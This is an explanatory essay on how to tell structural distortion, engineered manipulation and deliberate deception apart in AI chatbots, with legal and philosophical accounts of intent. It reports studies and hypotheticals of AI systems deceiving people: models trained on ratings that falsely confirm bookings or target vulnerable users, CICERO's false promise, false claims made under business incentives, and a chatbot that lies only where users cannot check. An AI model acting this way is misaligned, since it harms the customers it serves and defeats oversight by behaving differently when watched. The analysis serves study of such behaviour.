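# Deceptive intent and structural distortion in AI systems, and who is responsible for each

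## What is being distinguished, and who are the parties?

Chatbots and other systems built on large language models (programs that generate text one word at a time) sometimes give people false information. Much of it is a by-product of how companies train the models. Some comes from people who want the system to mislead. Researchers have also reported cases in which a system appears to select a false answer because the falsehood is useful. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about which of these to call deception. The word matters to them partly because people usually blame a deceiver more than someone who made an error.

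The cause of a false answer can be hard to find even when everyone agrees it was false. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy page ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02. Air Canada supplied no information about what kind of system its chatbot was, and the tribunal decided the claim without establishing why the chatbot had given that answer.

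### Four refund cases

Suppose a shop refunds only unopened goods, and only within 30 days of purchase. A customer asks the shop's chatbot whether she can return headphones she has already opened, and the chatbot wrongly replies that she can get a refund. That reply could have come about in four different ways.

In the *stale-data case*, the shop stopped refunding opened goods last spring, but the chatbot learned the policy from older text and nobody gave it the new version. It is likely to give the same wrong answer to anyone who asks about refunds for opened goods.

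In the *approval case*, training on customers' ratings has taught the chatbot to say yes when customers ask for a refund. Customers who heard that they would get one clicked the thumbs-up, and those who heard about the conditions mostly didn't. The shop's staff wanted satisfied customers and none of them wanted false promises, but they measured satisfaction before anyone had tried to collect a refund.

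In the *instruction case*, the shop's managers have told the chatbot to sound positive about returns and play down the conditions. It does so and promises the refund.

In the *concealment case*, the chatbot is given the correct policy and states it correctly when staff ask. Its training rewarded closing tickets (customers' requests for help), and promising a refund closes a ticket quickly. It gives the right answer to customers on the website, where the returns policy appears beside the chat window, but a false one to customers who write by text message and can't see the policy.

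The customer loses the same money each time, and her own conversation might read the same, word for word, in all four.

### How a chatbot comes to say yes

Given the text so far, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a language model computes the probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) that each word or piece of a word xₜ in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one candidate according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This picking is called *sampling*, and because of it the same question can get different answers. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 as the first word of its reply about the headphones and "No" a probability of 0.2, about one customer in five will get a reply that starts with the correct answer, "No", even though the customers don't differ in any way. A single transcript is therefore poor evidence of a pattern. The pattern in the concealment case would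 show only over many conversations with both sorts of customer.

The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well, much of it from the web. That text can include returns policies that shops have since withdrawn. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Judith Simon concludes that generative systems have no grounding in truth and that their correct answers are a matter of epistemic luck. This seems fair for a model that answers from memory about one shop's rules, but less so once someone puts the current policy into the model's input, because the model can then copy the right answer.

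*Preference training* usually follows. People rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters have traditionally been paid, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the commercial reasons for using customers' ratings instead: they are free to the company, and a model that pleases its users gets more use. The paper also reports an experiment close to the approval case. Simulated users asked a small model to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings taught the model to report that the booking had gone through. The model and users were not much like those of a commercial service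 in 2026, so the experiment is better evidence about the incentive than about how often real chatbots behave this way.

A shop that buys a chatbot may never train anything. It writes a *system prompt*, text that the software places before every conversation and that customers normally don't see. The managers in the instruction case would put their instruction there. A careful shop would also include its current returns policy, which would probably fix the stale-data case.

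Some models also write out reasoning before they answer, often where the customer can't see it. The model produces this reasoning by the same sampling as the answer, and training can distort it, so it may not show why the model answered as it did. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad, they found some passages consistent with strategic manipulation of users. More often, the reasoning was skewed towards justifying whatever the ratings had rewarded.

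### Three kinds of misleading output

*Structural distortion* is systematically misleading output that arises from data, training, grading or design, without the system or any person intending it. The stale-data and approval cases both belong here. *Engineered manipulation* is misleading or pressuring behaviour that people built into a system or instructed it to show, as the managers did in the instruction case. In *deception by the system*, the system itself gives a false answer because that answer misleads. The concealment case looks like this. People dispute whether a machine can act for such a reason, and whether deception requires intent at all. Simon, for example, also applies the word to unintended cases.

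*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. These origins match the stale-data, approval and concealment cases fairly closely, but none matches the instruction case. The paper's scale measures how far the system pursues a goal, and a chatbot that follows a dishonest order may have no goal beyond following it. This gap is a problem for assigning blame, because a written order is about the clearest evidence of intent an investigator could find.

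They also treat the scale as a continuum. One false sentence can fit two explanations at once, for instance when a weak tendency towards some goal influences the choice of words without anything like a plan. They apply the label to the best-supported explanation of the output, and nobody can determine it from the output alone.

An experiment can still distinguish some of the cases. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that reverses the refund story. Here the company owes the customer something, often a refund, and would rather not provide it. Before the conversation starts, the researchers ask the same model a neutral question about what the policy and the customer's record entitle the customer to. They score only the cases the model answers correctly, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation.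 In some runs, they then give the agent a private business objective that favours the company, without instructing it to deceive. In others, they order it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation.

The researchers tested 18 models in eight areas of customer service. When given only the business objective, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several areas. Explicit orders to be dishonest raised the rate substantially for most models. Obeying a dishonest order and making false claims under incentive alone are therefore different behaviours, and a model can be prone to one without showing much of the other. A false claim under incentive is still weaker evidence than the concealment case assumes, because it shows that the model could state the truth a moment earlier but not that it chose its words for their effect on the customer.

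Real incidents often mix the kinds. In the instruction case, the managers asked for silence about the conditions, but the chatbot made a false promise. Earlier training on ratings may have contributed to that promise. A second experiment by Williams and colleagues falls between the approval and concealment cases. Their simulated users talked to a chatbot in a therapy-like setting, and as few as 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged only them, behaving properly with everyone else. This selectivity resembles the concealment case, but it came from ordinary optimisation of ratings, and no one had told the model to look for vulnerable people.

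In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) likewise expect many concrete scenarios to combine several of their risk areas. Two of those areas are *mistakes*, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will, and *misalignment*, where it knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They use "know" very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a sort of instinct. The stale-data case is a mistake under this scheme. The approval case could well count as misalignment, even if nobody would say the chatbot had lied.

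"Structural distortion" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, and is easily confused with *structural risk*, which some safety papers use for something else. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed a "structural perspective" on how a technology changes the situation in which people, firms and states compete, so that harm can follow without accident or misuse. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. The stale-data case doesn't meet that definition, because one employee with the new policy text could have fixed it. The approval case might partly meet it, if shops that refuse to train on ratings lose customers to shops that train on them.

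### Developers, deployers and users

The *developer* trains the model. The *deployer* puts it into a product or service, and the *user* uses it or receives its output. In the refund cases, the deployer is the shop and the user is the customer. Each sees a different part of what went wrong. The developer chose the training data and the grading but has probably never read this shop's returns policy. The shop knows its policy and writes the system prompt but usually can't inspect the training, and the customer sees only one conversation.

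One firm can hold two of these roles. If the shop in the approval case trained a finished model further on its own customers' ratings, it acted as a developer as well as a deployer. Papers also use these terms differently. When discussing misuse, Shah and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, so a dishonest shop could be a "user" in their sense.

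The chatbot is not a fourth party, at least in the tribunal's view in Moffatt's case. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

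### Levels of fault

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute for legislatures, defines four levels of culpability. A person acts *purposely* when they consciously aim to cause the result, and *knowingly* when they are aware that the result is practically certain. A person acts *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* when they fail to notice such a risk but should have. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a casebook note, explains that this order runs from most to least culpable. For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Civil claims can require less, and Air Canada lost one because it had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate.

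The stale-data case can involve any of the four, depending on what the shop's managers knew and wanted. If nobody thought to ask whether the chatbot had the new policy, they were negligent at most. If an engineer had warned them that policy changes might not be reaching the chatbot and they carried on, they were probably reckless. If they had seen in the complaint log that the chatbot was making the false promise every day, they acted knowingly. A manager who suspected this and avoided opening the log may also have acted knowingly, because under the Code being aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes it is false.

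Finally, the managers might have left the old text in place because it sold headphones. They would then be acting with purpose, intending the customer to believe something false, and the case would become engineered manipulation. Without that purpose, it remains structural distortion, however badly the managers behaved. A finding that no one intended the falsehood therefore does not rule out recklessness or negligence.

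These levels apply to persons, a term that in the Code can include corporations but does not mention software. In the concealment case, one can ask whether the shop was negligent to reward closed tickets without checking how the chatbot closed them, but asking whether the chatbot acted purposely first requires an account of what a purpose would be in a machine.

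## Can a system deceive without intending to?

We can say that the shop's chatbot *misled* its customer without deciding whether a machine can have purposes. Whether it *deceived* her depends on whether deception requires intent. Many philosophers think it does, but others disagree. Biologists study deception in fireflies and snakes, which presumably intend nothing, so they have had to define it by something other than intent, and AI researchers have borrowed from their work.

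### Deceiving on purpose

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon argues that this is too broad in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive anyone who saw it. So would a speaker who announces a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, if a listener then expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that this speaker misled the listener but did not deceive him.

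The traditional definition adds intent, so that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The attempt has to succeed, so if the customer doesn't believe the chatbot, nobody has deceived her. Deception doesn't require a lie, or even a statement. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase as if for a holiday. A true statement can also deceive, if the speaker chooses it for the false impression it leaves. The managers in the instruction case could therefore have deceived customers even if the chatbot had said nothing false and had only left out the conditions. The chatbot wouldn't have to be a deceiver itself. Mahon notes that people can lie to others through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine.

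On the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, deception in the strict sense is intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The deceiver doesn't have to believe it is false. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Carson's definition covers Michael, though Mahon doesn't find the bridge example decisive. A program with no beliefs would also meet Carson's weaker condition about belief, so it would lack only the intention.

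The intention condition distinguishes deceiving people from telling them something false by mistake. Under it, nobody deceived the customer in the stale-data case, which seems right. In the instruction case, the managers deceived her if they wanted her to believe something false. The concealment case can't be settled without an account of what an intention would be in a machine. The approval case is awkward because the chatbot learned to say yes because customers believed it and rewarded it for that, yet under the strict account its promise is no more deceptive than the one based on stale data.

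### Doing without intent

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a definition of deception in 1977 that leaves out intent. Under it, one person deceives another by causing them to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss out on a true one. Allowing any of these to happen also counts. Under this definition, all four refund cases are deception.

Judith Simon defends a broad usage of this kind for AI in her Blog of the APA essay. She gives three reasons: the harm can be the same without intent, outsiders often can't tell whether there was any intent, and a definition that doesn't require it makes it easier to hold AI developers responsible.

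The point about harm is correct for the refund cases. But the customer would lose the same money if she misread a correct policy page, and nobody would say that the page's author had deceived her. Simon's point about evidence is better, because intent is often hard to prove in people and harder in programs. A court or regulator can address that difficulty by changing what a claimant has to prove, without redefining "deceive". The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's answer without finding that anyone had deceived Jake Moffatt.

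Simon supports her choice with an analogy to discrimination law. The doctrine of *disparate treatment* requires a claimant to show that someone meant to discriminate, while *disparate impact* requires only that a practice affects groups differently. She wants deception to work like disparate impact, on the ethical premise that people with more power bear more responsibility for what they do and fail to do. The analogy supports her view of responsibility more than her choice of terms, because lawyers kept both doctrines and gave them different names.

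Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than people ordinarily apply to each other, and offers new definitions to support those standards. A society could adopt such standards for AI and still think that people deceive only when they intend to.

The main objection to an intent-free definition is that it covers too much. If causing false beliefs is enough for deception, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees deceives everyone who reads it on a cold morning. Chisholm and Feehan wrote about persons, but once their definition applies to software, it is hard to see how it could exclude the thermometer. The part about *allowing* false beliefs makes the definition broader still, since a shop would deceive every customer it never told about its returns policy.

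Simon grants that her usage blurs the difference between suffering a deception and making a mistake, and accepts this for ethical reasons. But it makes the chatbot harder to repair, because the same label covers an outdated policy, which needs new text, and a bad reward, which needs new training.

### The firefly's signal

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the *Photinus* males that approach. Biologists call this deception without attributing any intention to the firefly. *Deception: A Functional Account* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) describes a dilemma in defining deception. A definition that requires intention excludes the firefly, but one that doesn't needs another way to distinguish deception from error.

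The usual solution in biology is to ask who gains and who loses. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the idea a mathematical form. Let q be a state of the world and m a signal. The information that m carries about q is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

This is positive if the signal makes q more probable and negative if it makes q less probable. A signal carries *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Suppose the shop gives refunds on half of the items that customers ask about, and nine in ten of the chatbot's "yes" answers are about those items. When it says yes about the opened headphones, the probability of "refundable" rises from 0.5 to 0.9 (about +0.85 bits), and the probability of the true state, "not refundable", falls from 0.5 to 0.1 (about −2.32 bits). The reply carries misinformation, even though the chatbot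 is usually right when it says yes and may have made a mistake.

Misinformation alone therefore can't distinguish deception from error. Skyrms's account, as Artiga and Paternotte reconstruct it, adds that the sender systematically benefits from signals of that type and the receiver systematically loses, as when the firefly gets a meal and the male dies.

Artiga and Paternotte reject the two added requirements, that deception must benefit the deceiver and that it must harm the target. People tell white lies that help the listener, and sometimes lies that harm the liar. They also cite Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, who limped after a fight but only when his rival Nikkie was around. If the limp stopped Nikkie from attacking, it deceived him, whether or not he was worse off for leaving Yeroen alone. The argument is weaker for animals than for people, because they found no real case in nature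 of deception that helps its target or harms the deceiver, and had to invent examples. Telling people what they want to hear, as a chatbot might, is closer to a human white lie, so their argument applies to it fairly well.

They propose using *function* instead, meaning the effect that explains why a thing exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A flash, a colour pattern or a sentence is deceptive if it misinforms someone or keeps some information from them, and if doing so is its function. Natural selection gave the *Photuris* flash that function. A speaker's intention can give a sentence the same function, as in their example of Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations. On this account, intentional deception is one kind of functional deception.

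This account distinguishes error from deception well. A capuchin monkey that mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator gives an alarm call and misinforms its group. The call is an error, because capuchins have alarm calls only because such calls were true often enough. Subordinate capuchins also give alarm calls when there is no predator, to distract dominant animals and get at the food. The stuck thermometer is an error too, since nobody keeps it for its false reading. But if a shopkeeper jams the needle to hide a failing freezer, the reading acquires the function of misleading the food inspector.

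One objection is that traits take generations to spread, and deceptive ones may never become established because their targets evolve to detect them. Artiga and Paternotte reply that recent selection is enough to give a trait a function, even if the trait hasn't reached the whole population. But they do require some history of selection. If a sudden mutation made many animals misuse a signal at once, Artiga and Paternotte would call the misuse something like a collective error, because its misleading effect did not explain its spread.

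By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer can be an error at first and functional deception later, even if the words stay the same. Suppose a chatbot in training happens to say yes about the headphones. That first yes is an error. If training then makes the answer more likely because customers believed it and approved, later yeses are functional deception. The functional account's main practical weakness is that an investigator needs the training history to tell the two apart. The customer never sees that history, and the shop may not have it either.

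Some philosophers now apply the functional account to people too. According to *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. A salesman might keep using a vague phrase for years because customers who misunderstand it buy more, yet never notice why it works. He would be deceiving them on this account but not on the strict one. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Vladimir Krstić writes that he planned to treat deception as a kind of manipulation until papers by Don Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte changed his mind.

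### Versions for AI

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines deception without requiring intent, because intent is hard to ascribe to existing AI systems and perhaps to future ones. The paper adapts a definition that biologists wrote for animal signals. Under the adapted version, an AI system deceives a person if the person registers a signal Y from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, the response would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is false. Y can be silence, because people want an AI system to cooperate with them, which nobody expects of a rival animal.

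What could benefit a chatbot is not obvious, so Kenton and colleagues suggest looking at its training objective, where a benefit would be a higher reward or a lower *loss* (the error score that training tries to reduce). A false statement without such a benefit is an error. They draw the distinction for practical reasons. Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never get rid of all of them. But developers design the objective, so they may be able to stop it from rewarding false beliefs.

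In the approval case, the chatbot says "yes" and the customer clicks the thumbs-up. Her click raises the chatbot's reward and would make sense if a refund were coming, but none is, so the chatbot has deceived her. In the stale-data case, predicting the old policy text well also lowered the chatbot's loss during pretraining, but that didn't depend on any customer's response, so the outdated answer is an error rather than a deception.

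This definition has a gap. Suppose the shop with the outdated chatbot also collects ratings, and a happy customer clicks the thumbs-up. If that click counts as reward, the outdated answer meets all the conditions for deception only because the customer happened to click. Under Artiga and Paternotte's account it is still an error, because the click came after the answer and can't explain it.

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), tries to separate deception from errors that happen to benefit the system. If a model invents a reference because it lacks the real one, and the invention impresses a user, that is still only an error. The survey counts a false output as deception when it becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what people believe and do. It also claims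 that lucky errors don't recur reliably, but the stale-data case is a counterexample, since the chatbot gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. The test therefore has to rely mainly on whether a falsehood becomes more likely as its benefit grows.

Their formal definition has a different problem. As Chen and colleagues claim, it avoids assumptions about the model's intent, but nobody can apply it to a chatbot without first saying what the chatbot believes. In the definition, a signaller sends Yₜ, and the receiver forms a belief Xₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The signal is deceptive if Aₜ brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, Aₜ is rational given Xₜ, and Xₜ differs from what the *signaller* believes. Xₜ doesn't even have to be false. Elsewhere in the survey they speak simply of false beliefs, which is easier to use.

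Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour and don't require the system to have literal beliefs or goals. Their best-known example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta tried to train CICERO to be honest. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. CICERO made the false promise after agreeing to the plan, and the promise served the plan, so a change of mind doesn't explain it.

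They also count imitation as deception. Models that learn from human text repeat its misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis. This fits their own definition poorly. England's false belief helped CICERO to win, but a reader's false belief about knuckles doesn't help a model imitate text. If imitation counts, the stale-data case probably does too, because that chatbot imitates a withdrawn policy, and the definition becomes almost as broad as Chisholm and Feehan's. If the false belief must be a means to something, imitation doesn't count, and the definition better separates deception from error. Park and colleagues might not mind much either way, since they care more about the risk from such behaviour than about its philosophical classification.

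### Indifference and banality

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Hicks and colleagues applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. Chen and colleagues summarize them as seeing "reckless disregard for the truth" in its output rather than an intent to deceive.

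"Indifferent to the truth" suits a program that learned by predicting text, because prediction rewards a likely sentence whether or not it is true. The description also covers answers that happen to be right, which makes it a poor test for deception, since a customer who gets a correct answer has no complaint. "Indifference" is also a slightly odd word for a machine, since a working thermometer cares no more about the temperature than a broken one does. How indifferent a given model is to the truth is partly an empirical question.

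Chen and colleagues admit that some bullshit would meet their criteria for deception. If careless but engaging answers keep users coming back, and usage figures then influence which model the company deploys, the false beliefs those answers cause have begun to bring benefits. Chen and colleagues would reserve the word "bullshit" for output whose benefits are coincidental. A false answer can therefore originate in indifference and become common through later selection.

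The media scholar Simone Natale's term *banal deception* refers instead to the everyday illusions that designers build into media technology and that users largely go along with, such as the friendly voice of a digital assistant. Simon's Blog of the APA essay describes similar illusions, including the belief that a chatbot understands or feels for its user. People credited ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, with empathy even when they knew what it was. Simon also describes how users can mistake generated text for text the chatbot has looked up. The customer with the headphones may well assume that the chatbot looked up the returns policy, when it may only have produced a likely answer.

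That assumption makes her trust the promise in all four refund cases. The people who gave the chatbot its helpful manner probably wanted her to trust it, but not to believe something false about refunds. Researchers who questioned ChatGPT users have since stretched Natale's term to cover any false, inaccurate or misleading answer, including outdated ones. Used that widely, the term raises the same problem as the stuck thermometer. Natale's narrower sense helps explain why people believe chatbots, and it is compatible with any of the other accounts.

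### Where each account puts the refund cases

| Account | Stale-data | Approval | Instruction | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: false belief caused on purpose | No | No | Yes, by the managers, if they wanted customers to believe something false | Only if a chatbot can intend |
| Intent-free: Chisholm and Feehan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functional: Artiga and Paternotte | No | Yes | Yes, if the managers meant to mislead | Yes, if training reinforced the promise because customers believed it |
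| Benefit to the system: Kenton and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | No, apart from lucky errors under Kenton and colleagues' wording | Yes | Unclear, because the shop gains and the chatbot may not | Yes |
| Means to another outcome: Park and colleagues | Only if imitation counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to truth | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit from the chatbot, but the managers care about the truth | Poor fit, because the answer depends on who can check it |

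The strict and intent-free accounts differ on almost everything else, but both treat the stale-data and approval cases alike. The functional account separates them. Both cases are structural distortion, but in the approval case, customers gave the promise a thumbs-up because they believed it. If they had known that the shop would refuse the refund, most would presumably have clicked the thumbs-down, and training would have made the answer rarer. In the stale-data case, no one's false belief helped make the answer common.

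One can dispute what the ratings selected for. Customers also rewarded the chatbot for true yeses, so perhaps training selected for good news and the false promises were a side effect. The booking experiment by Williams and colleagues is less open to this objection, because a false report that a booking has gone through pleases only someone who believes it. The shop could test its own chatbot by asking customers for ratings twice, once after the chat and again after they have tried to collect. If false yeses score well the first time and badly the second, the early ratings were rewarding a false belief.

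Calling the approval chatbot's promise functional deception doesn't make the chatbot guilty of anything, any more than it does the firefly, but it does affect how to fix the problem. Giving the approval chatbot the current policy might not be enough, because it learned to say yes from customers who were pleased to hear it, and it may keep saying yes even when it has the correct text.

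## What would it mean for an AI system to intend to mislead?

The functional account explains a misleading answer by whatever made the answer common in training, whereas an intention is something the system would have when it answers. If the shop's chatbot intended to mislead the customer, it promised her a refund in order to make her believe she would get one. People usually explain such a choice by what the speaker wanted and believed, but philosophers disagree about whether a program wants or believes anything. Several definitions avoid the dispute by describing wants and beliefs in terms of behaviour.

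### The intentional stance

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance* when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) applies this idea to language models. For them, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict what it will do. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. For example, a sales chatbot that wants orders and believes an item has sold out may well tell a customer that the item is in stock.

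Programmers already describe AI systems as having beliefs. One might say that Google's model Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, and expect a correction in the prompt to stop the errors. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced replies like a chatbot's, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed their replies were cooperative. He then asks whether the same is true of the models. Behaviour other than deception also raises this question. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, point out that models sometimes use new names for new things, which would be easier to explain if they had beliefs, desires and intentions.

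Some philosophers hold that successful prediction isn't enough to show that an agent believes something. They think some structure inside the agent must also represent what it believes, such as a sentence in an inner language. Smith and colleagues think such a structure might be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. Their view need not be so generous that it counts a stuck thermometer as believing it is 20 degrees. Attributing that belief to the thermometer adds nothing to our predictions, because anyone who knows that the needle is stuck can already predict every reading.

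### Three conditions for deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used this approach to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates their definition in three steps.

One account of intent to mislead starts with belief, which it replaces with *acceptance*. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. Suppose a sales bot tells a customer that some headphones are in stock but puts her order on the waiting list. It is acting as though they are out of stock. If the bot would act the same way whether it observed that they were in stock or out of stock, its behaviour can't show what it believes about the stock.

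A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it might meet. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over another. We can test this by asking whether the other policy would have been at least as good for the agent if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

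The definition of deception combines the two. An agent S deceives a target T about a claim if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
2. T believes the claim, and it is false;
3. S does not believe that the claim is true.

S can do this with a true statement or with silence. The third condition is as weak as Thomas Carson's, so it covers Michael, who had no idea whether the bridge was safe. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is stricter and requires a deceiver to privately keep an accurate picture of the facts. That would exclude Michael and any chatbot that makes up an answer without having the right one.

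The first condition is about what T does rather than what T believes, so some odd cases qualify. Suppose a bot offers a discount code to get an order, and the customer orders partly because she wrongly assumes that delivery is free. The bot has no information about delivery. All three conditions hold, because the bot intentionally caused her order, she believes something false, and the bot doesn't believe it. Yet few people would say the bot deceived her about delivery. It seems better to ask whether the bot intended her to have the false belief, which under the acceptance account means intending her to act as though it were true.

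### The test in numbers

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, express the test for intent as an inequality, adapted from work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who also proposed a measure of blame. Let π be the policy the agent chose, π′ an alternative, U the agent's *utility* (a score for how good the result is for it) and E the expected value. The agent intended the outcomes Y if, for some alternative,

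E_π [ U ] ≤ E_π′ [ U, with Y fixed as it would be under π ]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The outcomes must also be ones that the agent's choice can affect.

Suppose an *order bot* gains 8 by saying a sold-out item is in stock, because the customer believes it and places an order. If it tells the truth, it gains 4, with 3 from customers who are willing to wait and 1 for accuracy. It therefore says "in stock". Now suppose the customer would believe the item was in stock whatever the bot told her, perhaps because she trusts the product page over the chat. Telling the truth would then gain the bot 9, with 8 from her order and 1 for accuracy. The bot would no longer have a reason to prefer the falsehood, which gains only 8, so in the original case it intended her to believe the item was in stock.

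A *phrase bot* gets a reward of 5 for using the stock phrase "Yes, we have that!" and 1 for telling the truth, whatever the customer believes. If she were going to form the false belief anyway, the bot would still use the phrase because the reward would still be higher, so it didn't intend to cause her belief.

Many systems would have more than one reason for what they say. Suppose a *mixed bot* gains 6 from the order and a bonus of 2 for the phrase, but only 1 for the truth. Using the phrase earns it 8. If the false belief were guaranteed whatever the bot said, the truth would earn 7, and if only the bonus were guaranteed, it would earn 3, so in either case the bot would still use the phrase. If both were guaranteed, the truth would earn 9 and the bot would tell it, so the bot intended both. Ward and colleagues have a similar example, in which Alice gives to charity to help people, to look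 good and to save tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits.

| Bot | Says "in stock" | Tells the truth | Tells the truth, with the false belief certain anyway | Did it intend the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order bot | 8 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Phrase bot | 5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Mixed bot | 8 | 1 | 7 | Yes, together with the bonus |

The phrase bot misleads the customer as a side effect. In the 2024 paper's example of a side effect, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. This test detects what lawyers call *direct intent*, which is close to acting purposely in the Model Penal Code. Bob destroyed the car knowingly, which the Code treats as almost as serious. So even if the test shows that a system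 didn't intend to cause a false belief, the system may still have been able to predict it.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a similar test, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to trained agents. An agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. When the order bot says "in stock," it fails if the customer doesn't believe the claim, but the phrase bot succeeds as soon as it uses the phrase.

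A system can also give a false report without having any preference. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like a cover-up in the transcript. But the coins don't depend on what anyone believes, so the program would do this no more often even if the denial were certain to fool everyone.

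### Testing behaviour instead of payoffs

Investigators cannot look up a commercial chatbot's utility, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test, in which the investigator makes the outcome certain and sees whether the system changes what it does. This version gives the same result as the inequality if the system always adapts optimally for its own utility and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. They argue that OpenAI's GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but say it is unclear how far any language model meets them.

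In one experiment, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user suggested a banana unprompted, but continued when the user suggested an apple. By this test, it intended the user to say "banana" and didn't intend "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", so the test also detects intermediate goals.

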